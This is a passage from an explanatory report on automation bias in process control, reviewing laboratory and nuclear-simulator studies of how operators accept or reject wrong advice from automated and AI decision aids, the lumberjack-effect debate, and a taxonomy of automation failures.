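| Shift supervisor | The handover and her workload | Failing to tell her about the pump repair |
| Owner | The choice of tool, the time limit and the report on rejections | Asking for approvals that nobody could check, and discouraging refusals |
| Integrator | The links between plant signals and software | Using the wrong signal, and not testing the software with a pump stopped |
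| Vendor | The model, and reports from other customers | Failing to warn about a mistake it had already seen |

Any one of the five parties could have prevented the trip, which is why percentages of causal responsibility can mislead. Douer and Meyer's 2018 paper describes an older measure, the counterfactual pivotality model. It gives each person a score of 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice decided the outcome. In the setpoint case, each party's choice was already decisive, so N is 0 and all five score 1. If two supervisors could each have approved the change alone, and both did, each would score 1/2. The scores don't have to add up to 1, and adding a party doesn't reduce anyone else's score.

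Shares of compensation do have to add up to the whole. Douer and Meyer (2023) explain that the general rule in civil cases is all or nothing. If it is more likely than not that someone caused the damage, the court treats it as certain and awards full damages. Under comparative responsibility, a court instead divides the damages in proportion to each party's contribution. In many legal systems an employer pays for its employees' negligence at work, so the owner would normally pay the operator's and supervisor's shares. The operator is more likely to risk losing her job, her reputation or, in some industries, her licence.

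Contracts and statutes may divide responsibility differently from either method. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU law requires only the provider to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the company that assigns the overseers. In the setpoint case, for example, the vendor couldn't withdraw the owner's monthly report on rejections.

The division also has to change when the software does. Grote and colleagues want developers and users to negotiate control and accountability throughout the life of a system, because AI that learns from data changes with use and neither side controls the result alone. For the reactor, the owner, integrator and vendor could meet before each model update to agree who will test it with a pump stopped, who can delay it and who has to tell the operators. They should write down the names, because if the owner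 keeps no record of who chose the 30-second limit, an investigator will find only the operator's name in the log.

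## Laboratory experiments with automated advice

The break-even model requires estimates of how often a person rejects wrong advice and how often she rejects right advice. Both are easiest to measure in a laboratory, because the researchers write the advice and know when it is wrong. At a working plant, wrong advice that did no damage may never be noticed.

### Making the advice wrong on purpose

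In a typical experiment, researchers train people on a simulated task and randomly give some of them an automated aid. The aid works properly long enough for people to get used to it, then gives wrong advice. Following this advice is called a commission error. The aid can also fail to report a problem, and missing the problem as a result is called an omission error.

The group without the aid shows how many people would have got the same fault wrong anyway. Random assignment also avoids a problem with most data from real plants, where the operators who rely most on a tool may be the least experienced or on the busiest shifts.

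The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran early experiments on automated advice using a simulated flying task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they told participants that the gauges were completely reliable and warned them not to trust the computer completely. The people with the computer were still less vigilant than those who had only the gauges.

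In a NASA report, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an automated aid responded correctly 89% of the time, against 84% for people without it. But the aid was right about 88% of the time, so its users did about as well as if they had always followed its advice. On the six events where the aid failed, people without it were right 97% of the time and people with it did worse. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in a simulated air traffic control task. Compared with working manually, people were more accurate when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

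### A space capsule with an unreliable adviser

The experiments most like control-room work use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurs, such as a leaking or stuck valve or a failed sensor. The participant must diagnose the fault and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds. Meanwhile, she controls the affected part by hand. She must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears, so she has to divide her attention between the aid and other work.

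Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and then shows for ten seconds. This lets the researchers log which readings she opened before accepting a diagnosis. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, she also has to adjust the system and see how it responds.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students on this task and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The second had an aid that named the fault, and the third had one that also listed what to do. The fourth group's aid named the fault and carried out the whole response once the student approved it, the one-click approval described earlier. The researchers told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its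 diagnoses.

The students worked through five blocks of 40 minutes, with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got a nineteenth wrong.

Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, so the fault's difficulty explains few of the aided students' errors. The rate was 43% with the aid that only named the fault, 50% with the one that also listed actions and 36% with the one that acted on approval. These differences of one or two people per group could easily be due to chance. The results give no sign that students caught more wrong diagnoses when they had to carry out the response themselves, but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

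The aid still did more good than harm. Students without it misdiagnosed about 9% of the ordinary faults, or roughly 1.7 wrong diagnoses over the 19 faults. Aided students averaged about 0.4, nearly all from the one fault that the aid misdiagnosed. They also did better than the aid alone, which would have made one mistake in 19. They rejected 57% of the wrong advice and almost none of the right advice, so in the break-even model their review was worthwhile at almost any ratio of costs.

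At these rates, the aid would have made the students' diagnoses worse only if it had been wrong more than about one time in five. People who saw that many mistakes would probably check more carefully, so the real threshold may be higher.

### Looking without seeing

Judging by Manzey and colleagues' logs, a failure to check doesn't explain most of the students' commission errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, and the other seven had skipped at least one.

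Students who caught the mistake spent more time on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had made them stop and think. Students who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether such students had taken in what they saw. They gave 88 new students the aid that acts on approval, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them hadn't opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was far too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.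 Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

The numbers are small, but they matter for anyone who plans to audit approvals. A log can show that an operator opened the right trend displays before clicking "approve", but not that she noticed anything on them. For better evidence, the owner could ask her to enter the value she read, at least for a sample of decisions. A wrong value would show that she hadn't taken it in.

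Most students kept checking. In the first experiment they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and they gave up only the readings that were useful but not essential. The share of necessary steps they completed fell from 98% for the easiest checks to 91% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid acted for them did the fewest steps, and they mostly skipped adjusting the system to see how it responded. For the reactor, the equivalent might be nudging the vent valve to see whether it is stuck. Over a long shift, operators are more likely to keep doing checks that take one glance than checks that require an experiment.

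### One bad diagnosis as a vaccine

The second experiment also tested whether people become more careful after the aid has made an error. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the other half received none until the end. Nine of the 44 students who had seen no earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one (5%).

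After an early failure, students' stated trust in the aid dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking thoroughly even after their trust returned, opening 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for students who had seen no failure. A manager who relies on surveys of trust could therefore wrongly conclude that the failure no longer affected how carefully people checked.

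A longer run of good advice had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected it to make people more careless. Among students with no earlier failure, 27% followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 14% after twenty.

This kind of training seems to teach people about one particular failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, gave 24 students an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults, and analysed the results of 23. During training, half the students saw the aid miss two of ten faults. The researchers only told the other half that it might fail.

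In the test, the aid gave nine correct alarms before it first missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed the fault too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault soon after, 22% and 18% missed it, because by then the first group had also learned from experience.

The aid misdiagnosed the last fault in the test, and 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, even though every student had also experienced two missed faults in the previous hour or so. The training with missed faults made no difference to this rate. The students had learned to watch for faults that the aid didn't report, but not to doubt its diagnoses. Bahner and her co-authors note that their laboratory had earlier found the reverse, with wrong diagnoses in training making people check diagnoses more but not watch more closely when the aid reported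 no fault.

| Experiment | Aid's failures that students had met | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | None | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | None | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | One wrong diagnosis | 2 of 44 (5%) |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed faults only | 17 of 23 (74%) |

The same laboratory, using much the same task and kind of student, measured rates of accepting bad advice from 5% to 74%. The experiments differed in the amount of practice, the version of the simulation and the faults, and nobody can say how much each of these mattered, so no single figure is a reliable estimate of how often operators accept bad advice. Differences between groups within an experiment are better evidence, because those groups did the same task.

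Owners should therefore include each kind of failure in simulator training. An AI tool for the reactor could miss a stuck vent, report a stuck vent when the sensor has drifted, or identify the right fault but recommend the wrong valve. Practice with the first kind may not help operators catch the other two.

### A formaldehyde plant where the AI was right

More recent experiments use a more realistic plant and a more modern kind of AI. Participants run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails, and the participant has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails and the backup starts slowly. If the tank loses too much pressure, air can get in and form a flammable mixture. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault could overheat the reactor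 while alarms flood the screen, and the participant has to keep the plant running for 18 minutes until a field operator can repair it.

The AI detects the fault early and shows the cause and a shortened procedure. It combines a probability model built from expert knowledge with a program, trained by reinforcement learning, that suggests exact settings. If a suggested setting falls outside the probability model's range of reasonable values, the participant sees only the range.

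Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people working with or without this AI. The group with the AI reacted and recovered faster, had fewer alarms, followed the prescribed settings more accurately and reported a lower workload. But the two groups were about equally successful at bringing the plant back to a safe state.

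The paper is inconsistent about situation awareness. The AI group scored lower in the detailed comparison, and the discussion repeats this, but the abstract and conclusion say that awareness increased. The paper also contradicts itself on overall performance, which the results section reports as better without the AI and the discussion as better with it. The detailed results deserve more weight than the summary, and they suggest that people worked faster with the AI but understood less of what was happening, which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument. Within the AI group, people who kept closer to the suggested settings tended to have better awareness, so following advice doesn't necessarily mean understanding the plant less.

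*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study from the same project, with 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, in four groups of 23. The first group had the basic alarm system. The second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen instead of on paper, and the fourth had all of this plus the AI. The researchers analysed data from 87 participants.

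Comparing the third and fourth groups isolates the effect of the AI. In the two easier scenarios, people with the AI reacted and recovered faster, with fewer alarms and better overall performance. In the hardest scenario, the only clear difference was that they acknowledged more alarms. The researchers also used two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success there:

| Group | First model | Second model |
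|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI | 31% | 45% |

The two models give conflicting results on whether the AI helped or hurt. Both show an improvement from filtering the alarms, and a direct comparison of error rates between the first two groups supports that finding. An owner with a limited budget and a noisy alarm system might do well to fix the alarms before buying an AI adviser.

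Amazu and colleagues used workload and situation awareness to predict errors, not to compare the four groups. People were more likely to fail if they rated their workload higher or their awareness lower. The link with awareness could mean that awareness prevents errors, or only that people feel they have lost track of the plant when it is overheating.

Neither study can show whether participants would override bad advice, because neither describes a condition in which the AI was deliberately wrong. Abbas and colleagues assumed that its suggestions were "ideally optimal" and counted any difference between the suggested setting and the participant's setting as human error. A participant who spotted a mistake and chose a better value would have got a worse score. The experiments are reasonable evidence of how much good advice helps inexperienced people, and they suggest that it may help least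 when the plant is in the most trouble. The two papers share a simulator and the same three scenarios, so their results aren't fully independent.

### The lumberjack effect

Onnasch and three co-authors published a meta-analysis of 18 automation studies in 2014. To qualify, a study had to vary how much of a task the machine did and measure routine performance. It also had to measure either performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or people's situation awareness beforehand.

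In a meta-analysis, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but was also associated with lower situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a 2020 reply to critics, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings. Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the effect holds for such professionals.

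In this research, an aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by stopping altogether, which leaves the person to do everything by hand. The first AutoCAMS experiment suggests that people who cope worse with one kind of failure don't necessarily cope worse with the other. Students whose aid carried out the response were the fastest while it worked, ordering the correct repair after 21 seconds on average instead of 28. When everyone went back to manual work in the last block, these students controlled the oxygen level slightly worse than they had at the start, while the other aided students controlled it better. The students whose aid had acted for them could still diagnose faults as well as anyone, so the skill that suffered was the one they had left to the aid. The rates above show that they were also no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

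So the lumberjack effect is a good reason to have operators practise whatever the software normally does, but it gives less reason to expect that an operator will notice a valve is the wrong one just because she has to open it herself.

How the aid presents its advice may matter more. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on simulated military command decisions, in which wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a single best option. This gives some support for showing operators several options, as GridOptions does.

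Manzey and colleagues also describe an early AutoCAMS study by Lorenz and others that bears on countdown designs. One aid acted automatically unless the student vetoed it within a fixed time. Students with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than students who had to carry out the recommended actions themselves, and they coped better when it later failed completely. This is surprising because a countdown gives the machine more power. One explanation is that deciding quickly gained them nothing, since the aid would not act until the countdown ended. With an approve button, a student who clicks sooner fixes the fault sooner. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. An owner could run a simple test of this explanation by making the approve button inactive for the first few seconds.

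### Warnings, accountability and other remedies

Warnings are the easiest remedy to provide and the least effective. The students who followed AutoCAMS's wrong diagnoses had all been told that it could fail and that they should check it. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That conclusion is too pessimistic if it means that training is useless, since a single experience of failure later cut commission errors from 20% to 5%, though it did not eliminate them.

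In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some participants accountable for their performance on a simulated flying task with an imperfect automated aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of the kind automation bias produces. This agrees with the theory that accountability can lead people to check more carefully, at least when the information they need is in front of them.

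In an earlier experiment, however, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful in general. The added accountability may have made little difference because pilots already answer for their decisions every day. Neither experiment tested holding people accountable only for overriding advice, which is what a monthly report on rejected advice does.

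In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, even though a bad reason might have exposed a bad recommendation. The tasks included judging whether a review was positive and answering law-school admission questions. In the formaldehyde plant experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand had better situation awareness, but that is only a correlation, and the advice was good.

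Explanations may work better in a control room if they point to something the operator can check. For example, if the system says a vent is stuck because flow through it has halved, the operator can check the flow gauge and will catch the mistake if the flow is normal. If the system says only that the vent is stuck, it may persuade her without giving her anything specific to check. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of explanation in process control.

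Another approach makes people think before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. They tested three designs, in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People disliked the most effective designs most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard.

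An owner could apply this by having the operator enter her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, if there is time. But she might become attached to a wrong diagnosis and reject good advice. Anyone testing the idea should therefore count how often operators accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice.

### What the laboratory leaves out

The AutoCAMS participants were engineering students, mostly in their twenties, with a day or two of training. Manzey and colleagues think the students resemble the people who run such systems, but the two groups are only partly alike in education and not at all alike in experience. A professional may notice that a reading "looks wrong" before she can explain why, but she may also trust the aid too readily because she has seen it be right many times. Experience doesn't fully protect people from bad advice, since radiologists at every level of experience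 read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong recommendation.

The students received a fixed payment, €70 in the two later experiments, whatever happened to the imaginary crew. Real consequences would probably make people check the software's advice more, but fear of causing an unnecessary shutdown might also make them follow it.

Faults were also unrealistically common. Six in 40 minutes is equivalent to 108 in a twelve-hour shift. A student who has just dealt with one fault is alert and in practice when the next arrives, unlike an operator who hasn't seen a real upset for months. The frequent faults probably make people perform better in the laboratory than they would at work, particularly at noticing faults that the aid misses.

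The students also always had readings a few clicks away that plainly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. The operator with the drifting pressure sensor may have no such reading on her screen, so the students' results probably overstate her chance of catching the mistake.

Tiredness doesn't always make people less careful with automated advice. The same laboratory tested 32 students on AutoCAMS by day and again at night, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they were more careful with the aid's diagnoses, apparently to compensate for their tiredness, but did worse on their secondary tasks. Perhaps they could keep this up because they knew the night would end and that someone was watching. The experiment provides little evidence about how people would perform on a fourth consecutive night shift.

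Each student also provides little data on the most important question, because a person can meet a first wrong diagnosis only once. A group of 14 therefore gives 14 yes-or-no answers. For the aid that acted on approval, the observed rate of 5 in 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 61%.

Long-term use is the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that carelessness and loss of skill develop over months or years, whereas their experiments compressed them into hours, and they suspect they underestimated the loss of manual skill. Most research on advice from algorithms has the same weakness. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour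 changes as they keep using the algorithm.

They separate the effects that such trials usually mix together. The immediate effect is the change when someone gets the algorithm for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change from having used it all along, so that

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the algorithm with people who never had it.

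Suppose operators diagnose 80% of faults correctly without AI, 90% on their first day with it and 84% after a year. The immediate effect is a gain of 10 percentage points, habituation reduces that gain by 6, and the overall effect is a gain of 4. If the AI then breaks down and the operators diagnose only 72% correctly, the skilling effect is a loss of 8. A one-day experiment would measure only the immediate effect.

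To measure all of these, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the algorithm throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. The first AutoCAMS experiment tested stopping on a small scale, since participants worked without the automated advice in the last block after two hours of using it. A company with a training simulator and several crews could run the full design over a year or two of refresher courses, including a few wrong recommendations in each course.

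## Simulator studies with professional operators

The students in the AutoCAMS experiments worked alone, but licensed nuclear operators have colleagues and written procedures that might help them notice wrong advice. Simulators let researchers watch professionals handle faults without endangering a plant, but the best-known study varied how much the automation did, not whether its advice was right.

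### What a full-scope simulator adds

A full-scope simulator calculates the physics of the whole plant, so cutting the flow of cooling water has the same delayed effects on the displays as in a real plant. A part-task simulator reproduces only one or two systems. A typical nuclear control room may have over 8,000 displays and controls, including more than 1,000 alarm tiles and 2,000 switches, according to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues. In AutoCAMS, two to four readings were enough to check most diagnoses, but an operator in a real control room also has to know which few of several thousand indications would expose a mistake.

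IFE, a Norwegian research institute, has three full-scope simulators in its Halden laboratory. They represent a pressurised-water plant, a Swedish boiling-water plant and a hypothetical future station with twelve small reactors. Professional crews run the simulated plants while researchers watch from a gallery. A crew can catch mistakes that one person would miss, because one operator can read out a value and another can object, but its members can also persuade each other of a wrong diagnosis.

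Realism makes the results harder to interpret because crews can reach a safe state by many routes, so two good crews may do different things at different times. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes the NRC's experiments, in which a former operator on the research team played the senior operator to keep the sessions alike. That makes comparisons easier but removes part of the real crew. Everyone in a simulator also expects something to break, so crews are probably more alert there than at work.

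### Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment

Nuclear operators do much of their work by following step-by-step procedures, with instructions such as "check this pressure, and if it is above the limit, open that valve". With a paper procedure, the operator reads the step, finds the gauge, judges whether the condition is met and acts. A computerised procedure system can take over some or all of these tasks.

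Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of IFE used such a system to test the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they compared manual operation with three increasing degrees of automation as licensed crews carried out realistic procedures on a full-scope nuclear simulator. According to Wickens and colleagues, the procedures tested the plant's pressure-relief system, and eight crews worked in each condition, in varying order. During the test, a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with the failure.

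Jamieson and Skraaning found that more automation had no clear effect on crews' workload or on how well they handled the stuck valve. Crews' situation awareness, meaning their knowledge of the state of the plant, rose with more automation. The lumberjack model predicts that more automation would reduce all three, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

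*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reports the statistics for what is almost certainly the same experiment, run at Halden in 2002.

| Measure | Effect of more automation | Test | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Higher | F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | More problems | F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 | 0.20 |
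| Response time, task performance and workload | No clear effect | None given | None given |

The effect size is partial eta squared. It is the share of the variation that the degree of automation accounts for, once the analysis has removed variation due to other known factors. It can be worked out from the test:

partial eta squared = (3 × F) ÷ (3 × F + 63)

This gives 0.20 for the operators' ratings, as reported, but only 0.11 for situation awareness. A footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* explains that the 0.30 comes from a linear contrast, a separate test for a steady rise across the four conditions. Testing for a steady rise is reasonable, but the overall result was borderline, so the data are better evidence that awareness didn't collapse than that automation improved it.

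### The five objections

Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey, two of whom had also worked on the AutoCAMS experiments, replied in 2020. Their most important objection is that the scenario involved a failed valve in the plant, while the procedure system kept working. They argue that a test of the lumberjack effect requires the procedure system itself to fail, by stopping, suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical change in the plant. A system that helps with faults and doesn't fail might well help people more when it does more.

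This objection seems right, and it matters a great deal for AI advice. An operator's ability to notice a stuck valve while following a correct procedure is weak evidence that she can reject a wrong procedure, possibly while her colleagues are following it.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the study had no measure of routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning themselves stated. Without one, the study can't test the gain in routine performance that the lumberjack effect predicts. In a table in their earlier article, Jamieson and Skraaning classified task performance from what seems to be the same experiment as routine performance, but the 2019 paper treats it as performance during a failure. Still, a study can disprove the predicted loss during failures without measuring the gain, so this objection is weaker than the one about the valve.

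The dispute over situation awareness is about the questionnaire given to the crews, IPAQ, in which operators judged how important particular measurements were in the plant's current state. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They would have preferred SAGAT, a method by the engineer Mica Endsley in which operators report the current values. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended IPAQ in their 2018 presentation, saying that its scores changed with the scenario and that it worked well in another Halden experiment. That shows that the questionnaire measures something real, but someone who knows a procedure thoroughly could score well on it without looking at the screen, and operators need to know the current values to catch bad advice.

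With only eight crews, each compared with itself under two designs, a standard test has an 80% chance of finding a difference if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews, and a lower chance if it is smaller, so the study could easily miss a moderate loss of performance. The analysis also seems to have used several scores per crew, because one score for each of eight crews in four conditions would give 21 where the formula above has 63. If those were scores for individual operators, they weren't independent, since people in one control room watch the same plant and talk to each other.

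Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that other Halden experiments with very similar methods had found the effects researchers expected. So the method can detect some effects, but this doesn't show how large an effect it could have missed here.

The last objection concerns the operators' own reports. Crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, as the lumberjack model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight because performance hadn't suffered. Wickens and colleagues ask why anyone would collect such ratings only to dismiss them. Jamieson and Skraaning could fairly reply that people are often poor judges of their own performance, but the ratings produced a clearer statistical result than the awareness score on which the paper's main claim rests. The ratings may also be an early sign of trouble that one stuck valve didn't reveal.

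Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They accused the critics of a misrepresentation, answered all five points and warned designers just as firmly as before that there was little evidence for the lumberjack model in complex work. Endsley later criticised their position too. Her side can cite a list of 26 automation-related aviation accidents and incidents, 58% of which involved people who had lost track of the situation. But such a list leaves out the flights on which automation prevented an accident, and it can't show that a lower degree of automation would have done better.

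Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that licensed crews can use a good deal of automation that works correctly without becoming obviously worse at handling a plant fault. Their critics have shown that the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate decline and didn't test what happens when the automation fails. Neither side has measured how often licensed crews reject wrong instructions from their own support systems.

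### Other evidence from professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning make a stronger case when they criticise the evidence for the model. Only four of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis included anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. More automation was associated with better routine performance for airline pilots, worse performance for the military personnel and no clear difference in the other two studies. None of the three studies that measured situation awareness found a loss.

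These results are weaker evidence against the lumberjack model than they seem, because the meta-analysis ranked conditions only by statistically significant differences. A small study that missed a real effect therefore received the same score, zero, as a large study that found no effect. Studies of professionals are usually small because professionals are hard to recruit.

Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed three other nuclear experiments for their presentation. In one, which used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The statistics suggest that the experiment had only six participants. Most were engineers who worked individually and didn't have to use the procedure system, although a summary table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators.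 The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about licensed crews.

A 2009 experiment at Halden used much more automation. The software took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators, who had never worked with anything like it, stepped in when systems failed. The researchers looked for moments when crews had lost track, using performance scores, video, interviews and a process expert who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases and 127 in which the crew had kept up. After examining the 17 closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The finding is exploratory because the researchers didn't compare the crews with others who had less automation.

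In the third experiment, from 1998, process experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by counting how often and for how long each controller, protection system and automatic program had acted. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on which formula they used. They took this as a sign that levels of automation may not describe real work at all. A milder conclusion is that researchers should vary one identifiable function, such as who carries out a step, rather than rate a whole plant.

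The nuclear evidence is mixed. Watkins and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Qing and others in which more automated procedures reduced workload compared with paper procedures but also reduced situation awareness, the opposite of the Halden result. They also cite research in which experienced operators preferred to reset alarms by hand even though an automatic reset was quicker and took less effort.

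### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If automation leaves operators out of touch, one remedy is to display what it is doing, which designers call transparency. For the reactor with the stuck vent, the screen might show that the controller has been opening the vent valve further every hour, why it is doing so, and how much more the valve can open. A presentation hosted by NASA examines whether transparency could be "a free lunch", keeping the benefits of automation while making its failures less severe.

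The Halden results are less favourable. Watkins and colleagues summarise a 2010 report by Skraaning, Eitrheim and Lau, who compared transparent and ordinary displays of automation in a nuclear control room. With the transparent display, operators had better situation awareness and trusted the automation more, but their overall performance didn't improve. They were worse at detecting disturbances in the plant, possibly because they couldn't watch the automation and the process at the same time.

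An owner who measured only trust and awareness would have called the new display a success, but higher trust combined with poorer detection makes wrong advice harder to catch. The experiment doesn't show that transparency is useless, since displaying the vent valve's travel adds one number, while a full account of every automatic action adds hundreds. But a designer who adds information about the AI should test whether operators still notice trouble elsewhere.

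Operators' trust may not track how well automation works. Watkins and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which nuclear operators' trust was inversely related to the automation's efficiency. They also cite 2019 Halden research suggesting that operators under high workload can settle on one explanation for odd readings without considering others. An AI that offers a confident diagnosis at a busy moment would give them such an explanation, and reading a long account of its reasoning might leave them even less time to think of another.

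### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the stuck valve was partly about words. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2024) argues that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond. It uses three aviation events to show what a narrow definition leaves out. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) sets out the pair's four-group taxonomy. The examples below apply it to the chemical reactor.

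| Group | What goes wrong | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failures | The automation's own program, logic, hardware or power supply fails | The AI software crashes, or a programming error gives the wrong valve opening |
| Systemic automation failures | The automation runs, but bad inputs, hidden plant faults, other automatic systems or unfamiliar conditions defeat it | A drifting pressure sensor leads the AI to recommend a needless release of hydrogen |
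| Breakdowns in human-automation interaction | The design misleads operators, hides what the automation is doing, blocks a critical action or divides the work badly | The screen shows the recommendation but not the age of the readings behind it |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | People set up, understand or manage the automation wrongly | The owner's policy assumes a check that nobody on the shift has time to do |

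Skraaning gives the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as his example of systemic failure. By his account, the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. Most of the wrong advice in the reactor examples is the same kind of failure. In the cases of the drifting sensor, the pump with the wrong signal and the vent valve that slowly opens and hides a blockage, the software does what its makers intended. A test in which the AI only switches off would not cover any of these cases.

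The groups overlap. An AI whose training data included no pump outages is working outside its limits when one occurs, which is a systemic failure, and its advice also misleads the operator, which is an interaction breakdown. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points to the limits of the concept of automation failure as the boundaries of the system expand. Once training, policy and crew communication are included, almost anything that goes wrong in an automated plant is an automation failure. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist for choosing test scenarios than as a theory of why operators make mistakes. An owner could take one scenario from each group and check which ones the simulator exercises have never covered.

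Halden has started to test failures in the systemic group. In its newer experiments, single operators run a simulated small modular reactor whose automation keeps working toward its goals without detecting a fault in the plant, masks the fault from the operator or works against another automatic system. Skraaning says the experiments aim to find out how such failures affect safety and to test ways of helping operators handle them. IFE (2024) scheduled a paper on the second experiment for its May 2025 meeting. These experiments come closer to the problem of wrong advice than the 2019 study did, though the operators work alone, without colleagues who might notice what they missed.

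The draft programme in IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2026* (2025) lists further studies of adaptive procedures and of operators who lose an overview display they rely on. Losing the display resembles returning to manual work in AutoCAMS.

### Approval or exception

The NRC's two latest experiments compared management by consent, which resembles a human-in-the-loop design, with management by exception, which resembles a human-on-the-loop design. In the latter, the automation proceeds by itself except in specified situations. Participants responded to a loss of all the plant's alternating-current power while also acknowledging changes on a separate set of gauges.

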